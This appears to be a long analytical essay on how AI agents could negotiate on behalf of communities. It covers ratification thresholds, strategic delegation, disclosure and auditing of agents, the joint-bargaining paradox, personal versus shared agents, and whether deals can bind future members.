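One possible explanation is that Boeing needed a deal more urgently in Seattle. Analysts estimated that the strike there, which stopped production of its bestselling airliner, cost it about $50 million a day. In St. Louis, the company said it was prepared for a strike, according to Fortune (2025). A community is likewise unlikely to gain much by refusing a deal if the counterparty can easily wait or use other land. Two disputes are too few to establish how often refusing a deal leads to a better one.

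Successful refusals may also change later talks. Before the first Seattle vote, a Boeing executive said the company "did not hold back with an eye on a second vote". Boeing then raised its offer by 13 percentage points. Members who remember this may reject a good first offer next time, and a counterparty that expects this will hold back part of what it could offer.

When members reject a deal, the agent also has to find out why. In June 2026, 67 percent of nurses in British Columbia rejected a tentative agreement. Their union's president said in *BC Nurses Reject Tentative Agreement* (BCNU, 2026) that for many nurses the vote was about more than the terms.

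After members of a union at the California utility PG&E rejected a contract in July 2026, the union polled people who had voted no and sought changes on three of their top four issues (IBEW 1245, 2026). The company responded with the same contract without the ratification bonus, and members rejected that too. IBEW 1245's *PG&E Physical Table Agreement* (2026) describes an improved deal reached in late October, which members can vote on until 30 December.

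### Sending an agent tougher than its members

People can also gain by choosing a representative who is harder to satisfy than they are, which economists call strategic delegation. Suppose every member of a community has a rate of 2 and the counterparty would go up to 6. An agent that acts on the true rate settles halfway, at 4, while one that acts as though members needed 4 settles at 5.

But the counterparty can do the same. If its agent acts as though its limit were 3, there is no deal, although any rate between 2 and 6 would have benefited both sides. Rota Graziosi (2009) reached a similar result in a model of two countries choosing negotiators. Each country chooses a tough negotiator to improve its bargaining position, and together these choices cancel the gains from agreement.

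Whether a tough delegate is the best choice can depend on the voting rule. Harstad's *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (2008) models districts whose delegates decide together whether to carry out a project and who pays for it. A reluctant delegate can demand more compensation if nearly all the delegates must agree. But if a small majority can make everyone else pay, an enthusiastic delegate is more useful, because the majority forms among those who are easiest to satisfy.

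When two communities bargain, both must agree, so each is tempted to send a tough agent. A community in a large alliance that decides by majority might instead want an agent that is more eager to make deals than its members are.

Strategic delegation forces a community to choose between being represented faithfully and getting better terms. If members have a rate of 2 and their agent holds out for 4, it will refuse an offer of 3 that all of them would have welcomed. In Harstad's model, the other side can see how tough a delegate is. A human negotiator may have a reputation for toughness, but a community can quickly rewrite an AI agent's instructions. The other side therefore has little reason to believe that the agent is tough unless it can inspect the instructions and knows that they will not change during the talks.

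A high ratification threshold can get better terms without misrepresenting anyone. Under a two-thirds rule, the agent for the community of one hundred can truthfully say that members would reject 4. Anesi and Buisseret cite experiments in which groups bargained more aggressively than individuals, so groups may not need much encouragement to be tough.

The counterparty still has to believe what the agent says about the vote. Putnam points out that negotiators have a reason to exaggerate how hard ratification will be. The other side has a reason to feign doubt that a deal will pass so it can demand more. A negotiator therefore wants to show that the current deal is sure to pass but a slightly worse one would probably fail.

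Before a 1978 summit, President Carter sent a senator to Bonn to help convince the West German chancellor that ending US oil price controls at once was politically impossible, but that ending them by 1981 was feasible. A community could hold a trial vote to help convince the other side of what its members would and would not approve. Bluffing has another drawback, because an agent that hides what members care about may never find a deal like the one for damaged pasture.

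### Which deals should need a vote?

Members could vote on every deal, on large deals only, or just on the mandate. *Representing a democratic constituency in negotiations* (Cardona and Ponsatí, 2015) compares a representative with full authority to one whose deals need ratification. It finds that the majority prefers full authority if the group can choose its representative or set the voting threshold. The majority prefers ratification only when those choices are limited or representatives are unreliable enough.

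Liu's simulated negotiations showed that reliability is a serious concern for AI agents. Cardona and Ponsatí's result also describes what the majority wants, and the forty might reasonably prefer a vote with a high threshold.

**Approving only the mandate** lets the agent close a deal at once, but it can rule out deals that members would have accepted. Putnam gives an example in which constituents rank two possible agreements and no deal:

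| Share of constituents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | No deal | B |
| 45% | B | No deal | A |
| 10% | B | A | No deal |

Either agreement, A or B, would beat no deal by 55 percent to 45. If people vote on instructions beforehand, B beats A by the same margin. If the other side will accept only A, a negotiator bound to B returns without a deal, even though a majority would have approved A.

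Anthropic's office market worked without ratification, but the stakes were small. Habermolt's discussions are not binding. Neither example shows what would happen if an AI system could commit a whole organisation to a deal.

**Voting on every deal** gives members the most control but takes time. PG&E made its final offer on 12 August 2026, and the union counted the postal votes on 8 October. Online voting would be faster, but members would still need time to read the deal and argue about it. If an agent brought them hundreds of small deals a year, many would stop voting, and the remaining voters would decide the outcome.

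**Voting only on large deals** reduces that burden, but someone could split a large deal into small ones. If members vote only on trades of more than 10 units, the agent could trade away all 100 of the community's units without a vote by making twenty trades of 5 units at a rate of 4. The member whose rate rises as nature becomes scarcer would gain from each of the first ten trades and lose from each of the last ten. The limit should therefore apply to the total traded since the last vote.

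A combination would probably work best. Members would approve the mandate, and the agent could then make small, reversible deals alone until their total reached the limit. Members would have to vote on large deals and on any deal, however small, that destroyed something irreplaceable. They could also vote on a promising deal outside the mandate, so agreement A in Putnam's example would still be possible.

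Where possible, the agent should bring members two deals that the counterparty has already accepted. That would make it harder for leaders to get an excessive trade approved by presenting it as the only alternative to no deal. The community should settle its thresholds, like its membership rule, before any offer arrives.

Counterparties also need reassurance, because members may reject a deal the agent has made. Congress once refused to ratify part of a trade agreement that American negotiators had made. Putnam recounts that a 1974 law tried to reassure other countries by guaranteeing a yes-or-no vote on future trade deals. The law also set up committees to keep American industries in touch with the negotiators. A community could similarly promise a vote by a fixed date, with no amendments, and keep representatives of its main factions informed during the talks.

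### How much can members see?

Ratification covers only the deals that reach a vote. To hold the agent to account for everything else, members must be able to learn what it did, judge whether it served them, and impose some consequence if it did not.

At PG&E, each ballot paper came with a link to the full agreement, and an outside firm ran the election, according to IBEW 1245 (2026). A value community should do at least as much. But members cannot tell from the text of a deal whether the agent could have got better terms, or which offers it turned down.

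But publishing everything would give away the community's lowest acceptable rate, because anything that thousands of members can read will probably reach the counterparty. Even a vote count would help the counterparty. If members approved a rate of 4 by 60 to 40, the count would show how many votes the counterparty could lose next time and still get a deal approved. Keeping the count secret, though, would hide how many members had objected.

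Putnam says diplomats also like secrecy because publicity often draws in people who would not much mind if the talks failed, which makes a deal harder to ratify. That may frustrate a leader who wants a deal, but the forty could see it as a good reason for publicity.

The solution is to keep secret only what the counterparty doesn't already know. It has seen every offer the two agents exchanged, so showing members those offers before they vote tells it nothing new, though the offers may help other counterparties. The most important secrets are the lowest rate members would accept and the agent's internal reasoning about it.

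| Stage | What all members see | What confidential reviewers also see |
|---|---|---|
| Before talks | Aims, voting rules, limits on the agent's authority | Lowest acceptable rates, full instructions |
| During talks | Who the counterparty is and what the talks cover | Every offer, every change to the instructions |
| Before a vote | Full text, offers from both sides, estimated effect on each group of members | The agent's reasoning |
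| After a fixed delay | All records except individual members' confidential answers | Individual answers, where needed to check a complaint |

The delay should have a maximum length, perhaps five years, because leaders could otherwise extend it indefinitely by saying they might bargain with the same counterparty again. Members also need to know that nobody has edited the records in the meantime. When the talks end, the operator could publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed file, a short code that anyone with the file can later recompute. Any edit to the file would change the code. The file should include a long random number, since the counterparty could otherwise guess the contents and check each guess against the published code.

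### Comparing the agent's choices with members' choices

Disclosure will achieve little if nobody reads the records, and hardly any of Habermolt's users corrected their agents. The courts' standard for unions is also too lenient to reveal ordinary mistakes. A community could instead audit the agent regularly by asking members what they would have done:

1. An auditor whom neither the developer nor the leaders chose draws a random sample of the agent's decisions.
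2. The auditor describes each decision to randomly chosen members, using only what the agent knew at the time and without saying what it did.
3. The members say what they would have done, and the auditor compares their answers with the agent's choice.

The samples don't need to be large. If 100 randomly chosen members answer, the result will usually be within about 10 percentage points of the figure for the whole community, even if it has a million members. With about 385 answers, the result will usually be within 5 points.

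Finding rare mistakes requires a larger sample. If the agent makes a serious error in one decision out of a hundred, a review of 50 random decisions has about a 60 percent chance of missing every error. With 300 decisions, the chance falls to about 5 percent. The auditor should also examine every large deal, since a single mistake in one could do great damage.

Disagreement alone does not show that the agent is at fault. If the agent of the community of one hundred accepted the offer of 4, sixty percent of members would agree with it, while refusing would have satisfied only forty percent. A pattern across many decisions is more revealing. Suppose the two groups disagree about 50 decisions and the agent sides with the sixty every time. Each choice has majority support, but under proportional representation the forty might expect to get their way in about 20. Whether this is a failure depends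 on what protection the mandate gave the forty.

An audit would also detect strategic delegation, because the agent would refuse offers that most sampled members wanted to accept. The auditor should therefore check the agent's choices against its mandate as well as against members' answers. If members knowingly approved a tough strategy, the agent has done what they asked, but if nobody told them about it, they never agreed to the terms on which it bargained over their forest.

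### Replacing the agent and paying for its mistakes

The threat of removal affects human negotiators before anyone carries it out. Humphreys describes a model by Hayes and Smith in which voters can respond to a bad deal by replacing the negotiator with someone more hawkish. The negotiator can cite this risk to argue for better terms. With an AI agent, the threat has to apply to the people behind the agent, such as a developer who would lose the contract or operators who would lose their jobs.

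Members can hold the agent to account only if the community can replace it. The community should own its members' interviews, the mandate and the records of past talks, in a form that another developer's system can read. The community could then test a replacement on past negotiations before giving it any authority. A randomly chosen panel could have the power to suspend the agent immediately, while a vote of members would decide whether to replace it.

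The community must also tell counterparties about a suspension. In American agency law, an agent that has lost its authority can still bind its principal if the other side reasonably believes the agent still has it. For the same reason, a community should publish the limits on its agent's authority in advance. A counterparty that knew any trade above 10 units needed a vote could hardly claim to have relied on the agent's word for a trade of 100.

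A vote should not automatically excuse the people responsible for a bad deal. Under the same body of law, principals who approve an unauthorised act are generally not bound by their approval if they didn't know the important facts. If an operator hid a better offer and members then ratified a worse one, their approval should not protect the operator. Members have much less reason to blame anyone else if they knew about the better offer when they voted.

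Even when the fault is clear, the person responsible may be unable to pay. A small developer that earns $100,000 for running an agent could not cover the loss of a forest worth $50 million. The community could require insurance, but insurers would have little experience pricing it. The community could also limit its loss by handing over the land in stages. For example, an agreement could cover 100 units in ten equal stages, with an audit before each stage and a right to stop if the audit found a serious fault. If the audit before the second stage found one, the community would have lost 10 units of nature. The counterparty would probably want a better price for accepting the risk that the deal might stop early.

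## Would one agent per person serve members better than one agent for all?

If a community finds one powerful agent hard to control, each of its hundred members could send a personal agent to the counterparty instead. No agent would then have to combine different members' views, and leaders would have no central negotiator to capture. But the number of agents negotiating also affects the terms that members get.

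### Why merging can weaken a group

Suppose three people can share a gain of 1, but only if all three agree. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their shares, x₁ × x₂ × x₃, which gives each person 1/3. Now suppose two of them appoint a single agent and split its share equally. There are now only two bargaining parties, and if the pair's share is y, the product y × (1 − y) is largest at y = 1/2. Each member of the pair therefore gets 1/4 instead of 1/3, and the outsider gets 1/2. Harsanyi described this effect in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox.

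It occurs in groups of any size. If k people merge and m outsiders do not, there are m + 1 parties, and each merged member gets 1/(k(m + 1)). Had everyone bargained separately, she would have got 1/(k + m). Merging therefore makes her worse off if

k(m + 1) > k + m

This simplifies to km > m, which is true whenever at least two people merge and at least one stays outside. A hundred members facing one counterparty would together get 100/101 of the gain if they bargained separately, but only half of it through a single agent.

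Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a coalition as an institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members, which fairly describes a community agent. In their explanation of the paradox, members who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for one. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, proved that when everyone must consent, five other rules for groups divide the gain the same way as Chae and Heidhues's formula.

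Other rules avoid the paradox by giving larger groups more weight. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, showed that a few reasonable conditions lead to rules in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant exponent, α. If α is 0, size makes no difference, and each member of the pair gets 1/4. If α is 1, the pair has twice the outsider's power, so each member gets 1/3, as she would have alone. If α is 2, the pair has four times the outsider's power, and each member gets 2/5. The conditions allow any α from 0 upwards, so they do not determine whether merging benefits the pair.

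*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) describes a bargaining procedure that would make α equal to 1 in this example. Each group picks a member at random to make a proposal, which the rest of the group must accept. A lottery then decides which group's proposal goes to the others, with each group's chance proportional to its size. This gives every person the same chance of setting the terms, whether or not she joins a group. In Vidal-Puga's earlier model, every group had the same chance in the lottery, so a person's chance fell as her group grew.

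This remedy rewards groups for adding people. In another of Vidal-Puga's examples, two people must agree on how to divide 1, and each gets 1/2. If one of them joins with a third person whose consent isn't needed, that pair gets 2/3 under the new rule. A community could increase its share in the same way by padding its membership roll. The counterparty also has to accept the rules of the talks, and it has little reason to accept ones that favour its opponent.

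Members may not need a remedy for the paradox if they can cooperate without bargaining through one agent. *On the Neutrality of Coalition Formation in a Pure Bargaining Problem* (Imai and Watanabe, 2005) models people who sign contracts to share their winnings but still bargain individually. Each person can then expect as much as she would have got without a coalition, so the paradox disappears.

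Such contracts can even give a group an advantage. In an example from Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, one person's payoff equals the money she receives, while each of the other two has a payoff equal to the square root of the money they receive, which makes them weaker bargainers. Bargaining separately, those two get half of the money between them. If a single agent represents them and divides the money equally, they get a third. But if they sign a contract giving one of them an amount proportional to the square of their total, her payoff is proportional to the total, so she bargains as hard as the outsider and the pair gets two thirds. This is a form of strategic delegation, and the other side could respond with a contract of its own.

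### When the counterparty can choose whom to deal with

The paradox assumes that any one person can stop the deal for everybody, but many counterparties do not need everybody. Suppose a firm needs workers to produce a gain of 1, and two are available. The table compares a firm that needs both with a firm that needs only one. It uses the Owen value, which averages what each party adds to the gain across different orders of arrival.

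| | Each worker's share if they bargain separately | Each worker's share if they bargain as one |
|---|---|---|
| The firm needs both workers | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| The firm needs only one | 1/6 | 1/4 |

If the firm needs only one of the two workers, it can play them off against each other, and fierce competition could leave them with almost nothing. A joint agent removes that threat, an effect that unions depend on.

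In a laboratory experiment reported in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024), one indispensable player bargained freely with two others. Players with more bargaining power earned more, but only when leaving out one of the other two was a credible threat. The results were considerably more equal than the theory predicted, apparently because people cared about fairness, and bargaining between AI agents might not turn out as equal.

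Merging can also benefit members if they can achieve more together without the counterparty. In an example Vidal-Puga discusses, two people can each earn 1 alone. If they could earn 2.5 by working together, merging would raise each one's share of a larger deal from about 1.22 to 1.25. If they could earn only 2 together, merging would lower it from about 1.14 to 1.13. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, show that cable operators can gain bargaining power over broadcasters by combining, even when their markets are unconnected. Two conservation groups that protect different forests might benefit in the same way.

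The community of one hundred is usually closer to the replaceable workers than to the three people who must all agree. Suppose each member holds a claim to one unit of nature, and a counterparty wants 50 units and would prevent up to 6 units of suffering per unit of nature. It could offer every personal agent slightly more than 2 and refuse to negotiate. Each of the sixty would be glad to see one more unit traded on those terms, and a single refusal would not make the counterparty raise its offer, since it could trade with someone else. It would get its 50 units for about 2 each. A community agent could refuse for everyone, and might settle halfway between 2 and 6.

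| | Rate | Each of the sixty | Each of the forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agents | About 2 | About 0 | About −300 |
| Community agent | 4 | +100 | −200 |

The figures are in units of prevented suffering. Even the forty, who would prefer no deal, lose less when the community bargains together. They could do better with separate agents only if each member had a veto, and a hundred vetoes would block many deals that nearly everyone wants. A high ratification threshold is a more practical way to gain bargaining power. In Sethi and Yoo's model, it raises a group's total share, while the group's size has no effect.

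### Stronger and weaker agents

Personal agents may differ in quality, and people with weaker agents can get worse deals. In Anthropic's office market, people with the stronger model completed about two more deals each than people with the weaker one. Over all four runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

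*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise reports that larger models in one family got better deals as both buyers and sellers. In the 9,840 simulated negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest models even agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, while the middle tier did so in 0.6 percent and the strongest models never did.

A member could not protect herself just by choosing the model with the best general test scores. In the same study, Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. Instructions also mattered. The prompts told each side how patient to be, and both sides knew both patience levels. These levels explained 90 percent of the variation in shares that the design could account for. But in Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.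 Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, cite an experiment in which results varied more when people wrote instructions for AI negotiators than when they negotiated for themselves.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns of a feedback loop in which wealthier people buy better agents, which then win them more wealth. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, add that people may also differ in how many agents they can run. But they see forces that could reduce inequality too. If the extra benefit of a premium model tapers off, a cheap one may be good enough for most purposes, and widely available agents could give people help that once required an expensive professional.

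*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two remedies that others have proposed: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with agents of similar ability. Such credentials might work in a market among individuals, but they would do little for a community negotiating with a large company, since the community cannot make the company send a weaker agent. Pooling money is simpler. If the best available agent cost $5,000 for one negotiation, few members would hire it alone, but a hundred could share it for $50 each.

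A shared agent gives every member the same negotiator against the counterparty, though members who brief it well may still have more influence over what it asks for.

### Public goods, cost, privacy and shared faults

Most of what a value community wants is a public good, which gives each personal agent a reason to let others pay. Suppose a landowner would protect a wetland for $10,000 and each of the hundred members would pay up to $300 to see it protected. Together they value it at $30,000, yet each personal agent does best for its member if the other members pay. The agents could sign a contract that takes effect only if all hundred pay $100, but any agent could threaten to refuse unless it got a discount. If the contract needed only 90 payers, each agent would try to be among the ten who pay nothing. A community agent with authority to charge every member could accept the landowner's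 price without negotiating each member's share.

Personal agents also multiply the work. If two communities each sent a hundred agents, up to 10,000 pairs might need to talk. Even a single pair can be slow. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents took 2.98 rounds on average, against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the study estimated that the delay would lose 21 to 34 percent of the possible gain if the penalty for waiting was high. Interviewing members would take about the same amount of work under either design, because a community agent has to hear from everyone too.

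Privacy is harder to judge. A leak from a community agent could expose every member, whereas a personal agent can directly expose only the person it represents. But separate agents give the counterparty more chances to extract information. Members of a value community often have similar limits, so leaks from a few agents could reveal roughly what the rest would accept.

Such leaks may do less damage today than expected. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave AI negotiators information about the other side's preferences. The agents understood it quickly and accurately but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the result. This may not last, because stronger models may learn to use such information.

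A personal agent can represent its member more faithfully because it doesn't have to merge that member's views with anyone else's, but it is only as accurate as what the member tells it. Running the agents on different models also gives some protection against a fault in any one model. Suppose a community has a hundred members, and any given model has a 1 percent chance of misreading a certain clause. If all the members depend on one model, there is a 1 percent chance that everyone's agent gets the clause wrong. If the agents make mistakes independently, on average one of them will get it wrong, and the others can warn its owner.

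Personal agents' mistakes may not be independent. Low and colleagues suspect that the similar opinions on Habermolt reflect a fairly general property of language models on such topics. Sharp and colleagues cite related research in which adding agents brought much smaller benefits when the agents were very similar. A hundred personal agents might therefore protect a community much less than a hundred independent ones would.

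### Adviser, coach or delegate

Members also differ in how much they want an agent to do for them. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 243 people in groups of three. Over nine turns, players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, and the other two separately accepted or declined it.

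Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help. The researchers measured each group's gains as a share of the maximum possible and compared them with an average of 53.7 percent for groups that had played without AI in an earlier experiment.

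| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's gains, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Share of proposals for which players used the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |

The remaining 21 percent of players wanted no AI. Only access to the delegate raised joint gains significantly, and the evidence for this is not strong. The probability of seeing so large a difference by chance was 3.3 percent for that comparison alone, but 10 percent after the researchers adjusted for making three comparisons.

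Zhu and colleagues think that people wasted good advice. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29 percent of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31 percent of those who used the coach for a proposal changed their draft. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because accepted proposals from the adviser created almost as much value as those from the delegate. The larger difference was in proposals people made without any AI, which were better in the delegate games. Good offers from delegates may have encouraged other players to make better ones, or more skilled players may have chosen not to use the delegate. Time pressure could also have mattered, since players had 60 seconds to make a proposal and the AI took more than ten seconds to answer.

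The result also depends on the researchers knowing exactly what each chip was worth to each player, which let them count it as a loss when a player overruled the adviser and gained less. Nobody can put such a figure on what a grove is worth to a community member, so she may have a good reason to overrule an agent that seems to know better. Zhu and colleagues themselves suggest that the smaller, more even swaps people prefer may help build trust over time.

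An agent can also score well while bargaining in a way its member would dislike. In the earlier experiment by Qian and colleagues, which used the same game and models from 2024, people achieved 59 percent of the possible gains and AI agents 62 percent in the version with three kinds of chip. But one of the AI models tended to make cautious offers that gave the other players much of the gain, while people proposed swaps that looked fair. A personal agent with the same habit could concede more to the other side than its member would.

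### Personal agents behind a community agent

A community could combine the two designs by having one agent negotiate with the counterparty while members' personal agents instruct it, watch it or vote on its deals.

When personal agents instruct the community agent, each one interviews its member and passes on her exchange rate, her limits and how bad it would be for her if talks failed. The full interview can stay with the personal agent, so a leak from the centre would reveal less. The community agent then combines the answers using a rule the members have chosen.

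Habermolt works partly this way, except that its agents produce a statement instead of a deal. Low and colleagues point out that when the same agents write and rank the proposals, an agent trying to get its own text chosen may represent its user's beliefs less faithfully. A community could avoid this by having the community agent draft possible deals and the personal agents only rank them.

Personal agents could act as monitors, doing the reading that members rarely do. If a member wants to protect her ancestors' grove, her agent could check every draft and alert her only if the grove appears in it. Having many monitors is useful only if they differ. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of noticing a particular mistake. Ten working independently would all miss it about 3 percent of the time, while ten copies of one model with the same blind spot would miss it 70 percent of the time. The community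 should therefore let members choose models from several developers, and at least some of these should differ from the model that negotiates. Monitors, like members, should not see the community's lowest acceptable rate.

Personal agents could also vote on behalf of absent members. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes theoretical work on whether artificial delegates that learn how residents vote on public budgets could replace absent voters. If all of the forty voted on the offer of 4 but only 35 of the sixty did, the offer would lose by 40 to 35. With votes from the 25 absent members' agents, it would pass by 60 to 40. Even if the agents cast five of those votes the wrong way, it would pass by 55 to 45.

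However, low turnout can be a sign that members have not thought about a deal, and automatic votes would hide that sign. The same review reports that delegation can lead to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. An agent should therefore need its member's authorisation to vote in her absence, and the community should publish automatic votes separately from those that members cast themselves. If a deal would destroy something irreplaceable, only the votes that members cast themselves should count.

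Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, in which an agent's decision takes effect after a set period unless its user objects. This could suit small deals that the community can reverse. They warn that the window would save little effort if people felt they had to check everything. Checking too little may be a more common problem. If members check as rarely as Habermolt's users did, the agent would in effect have full authority after a short delay.

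A mixed design could also restore some of the rights to talk that members lose by merging. The community agent could regularly draw a personal agent at random, as in Vidal-Puga's model, and base a proposal on what that agent's member wants. There is a 92 percent chance that at least one of the first five proposals would come from the forty, so the deal to trade only damaged pasture would probably come up early. The proposals should go to the other personal agents before the counterparty sees any of them. Otherwise the counterparty could learn which members are easiest to satisfy and try to make a deal with them alone.

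## Can a deal bind future members and members who change their minds?

The people who approve a deal may not be the ones who live with it longest. Suppose the community of one hundred leases land to a counterparty for forty years. If 2 percent of members die or leave each year and newcomers replace them, fewer than half of the people who could vote on the lease will still be members after 35 years, and some of those who stay will have changed their minds.

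A deal can bind a member in two ways. It may give her a personal duty, such as a yearly payment towards a wetland, and the community could cancel that duty for her alone. It may also let someone clear a forest she cares about. The community cannot release one person from that loss, so the deal has to stand or end for everyone.

### Four kinds of member

A member who changes her values after a vote has already had a chance to oppose the deal, and the counterparty has relied on the result. If a change of mind released her, members could agree to a deal and back out once the other side had done its part. But holding her to the deal means spending her money on something she now thinks is wrong. A sensible compromise is for the agent to keep the deal but use her new exchange rate in later talks and in any decision the deal leaves open.

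Someone who leaves has a better claim to be free of personal duties, because she no longer wants to act with the group. But her share then falls on the others. If a hundred members owe $10,000 for a wetland and twenty leave, each of the remaining eighty owes $125 instead of $100, which gives more of them a reason to leave. The community could hold people who leave to a small, fixed share of existing debts, but not to anything it agrees to afterwards. A large exit fee would do more harm than good, particularly in a religion, since it could trap people who have lost their faith.

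A person who joins later can read the deal first, so her decision to join is some evidence of consent, though the evidence is weak if only one organisation defends the forests she cares about. Someone born into the community, as many believers are, made no such decision. She can leave when she grows up, but she may lose family and friends if she does. The best argument for binding her is that she inherits what the community gained from earlier deals as well as what it gave up.

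### Promises against a later self

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse, whatever he says later. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think of him as having ceased to exist.

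Parfit thought that a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections, which can be stronger or weaker. If few of these connections link the middle-aged landowner to the young socialist, the two are in some ways like different people. The older man may then be less bound by the younger man's promises. But he may also be unable to release his wife from her promise, because she made it to the younger man.

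A community agent could find itself in the wife's position if a member told it to ignore her should she ever come to care less about forests. The agent would then have to decide whether she had lost her ideals or learned something, and her younger self is not a neutral judge of that. If the agent treated every change as corruption, a member who spent a week reading about how wild animals die could never lower her rate from 8 to 3. A member who fixed her vote for life would also be deciding about land that matters to everyone else, whereas the nobleman was giving away his own inheritance. The agent could protect her better with a delay than with a permanent lock, by waiting a year before acting on a sharp change in her values and then asking her again.

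### Jefferson and Madison

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter from September 1789, Jefferson denied that one generation may bind another. He began from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces. He argued that if a landowner could leave his debts attached to the land, he could spend the income of several future generations, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

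To work out how long a promise may last, Jefferson imagined a generation whose members all came of age at 21 and died 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he set the limit at the point when most of the adults alive when the promise was made have died. He used a French mortality table to calculate this as 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He thought debts, laws and constitutions should all lapse by then. He didn't think a power to repeal them was enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can preserve a law that most people oppose.

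Value communities lose members through departures as well as deaths, so the same method gives them different limits. A community that loses 2 percent of its members a year could bind itself for about 35 years, and one that loses 5 percent a year could bind itself for about 14 years.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the living inherit the earth along with the improvements the dead have made to it, and owe something in return for those improvements. A debt that pays for repelling an invader may help people for generations, and 19 years may be too short to repay it. Madison thought fairness required only that the burdens a generation inherits not exceed the benefits. He also expected expiry dates to cause trouble, because property would lose value as the date approached and people would fight over what should replace the old rules.

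Madison's other objection was that Jefferson's argument would also undermine majority rule. He argued that a majority may bind a minority only because everyone has accepted majority rule. Most people have never said they accept it, so Madison inferred their consent from the absence of open dissent. Without such tacit consent, he wrote, every law would need unanimous approval again whenever new members arrived.

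Silence is poor evidence of consent from someone who would lose her family by objecting. Madison had to rely on silence because nobody could question a whole nation, but a community's agent could privately ask each member, when she comes of age, whether she accepts the deal. A refusal need not cancel the deal by itself, but it could count towards a threshold at which the community reopens it.

A deal that destroys a forest is a hard case for both Jefferson and Madison. Expiry after 19 years frees a debtor, but it does not bring back old trees. Jefferson's own principle would arguably let members lease a forest but not destroy it. Madison's test would let a community destroy it if later members got something of equal value, but it is doubtful that they would if the counterparty prevents suffering for only ten years. People who join in year thirty may be glad that it did, but they will have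 neither the forest nor any continuing benefit that they could redirect.

### Why the community also needs binding promises

Paul and Victoria could end their deal over meat and charity at any time because each kept doing their part. A community often has to do its part first. For example, it might let the counterparty clear 100 units of forest now in return for a promise to prevent 400 units of suffering over forty years. If that promise lapsed after 19 years, the community would have received only 190 of those units.

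Jefferson imagined a case of this kind in which two French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the entire rent of France. He thought the living French would owe the Genoese nothing. Under his rule, a community that gives up land first would be in the same position as the Genoese lenders. Jefferson welcomed the prospect that lenders would be more careful and kings could borrow less for wars. Similarly, others would give a community little in return for promises its successors could ignore, and the community could not safely make concessions in return for anyone else's promises.

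### Asbestos victims who were not yet ill

American courts have had to decide who may settle legal claims for people who do not yet know they have them. Some diseases caused by asbestos appear as much as forty years after exposure. In *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a settlement between twenty former asbestos manufacturers and people with past exposure who had not yet sued, along with their families. Nine lead plaintiffs represented this whole group, which may have numbered in the millions. More than half of the nine said they were already injured, and the others had no asbestos-related condition yet.

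The settlement set a range of payments for each of four categories of disease, limited how many claims the companies would pay each year, and made no adjustment for inflation. With inflation at 3 percent, a $100,000 payment would be worth about $41,000 after thirty years. Class members could opt out at the start, but after that only a few claimants a year could leave the settlement and sue. The companies, however, could withdraw after ten years, according to *Mass tort class actions*.

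The Supreme Court refused to let the settlement proceed, partly because people's exposures, illnesses and legal claims differed too much for a single case. It also objected that the same representatives had acted both for sick people, who wanted generous payments at once, and for those who were still healthy, who needed a fund that would last and keep up with inflation. The Court doubted, without deciding the point, that any notice could reach people unaware of their exposure, let alone their future spouses and children.

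Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Stevens, dissented in part. He thought the majority underestimated the need for a settlement and should not have second-guessed a trial judge who had made more than 300 findings of fact. Later events give him some support. *An Experiment in Law Reform* reports that most states with heavy asbestos caseloads went on to adopt the settlement's central feature, postponing the claims of people who were not yet impaired so that there would be money for the sick. The settlement's basic design may have been more defensible than the way the parties reached it.

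US bankruptcy law gives future asbestos victims their own negotiator. Under section 524(g), which Congress added in 1994, a company can transfer its asbestos liabilities to a trust. The court must appoint a legal representative to protect people who may bring claims later. At least 75 percent of the present claimants who vote must approve the plan, and the trust must give reasonable assurance that it can pay similar present and future claims in much the same way.

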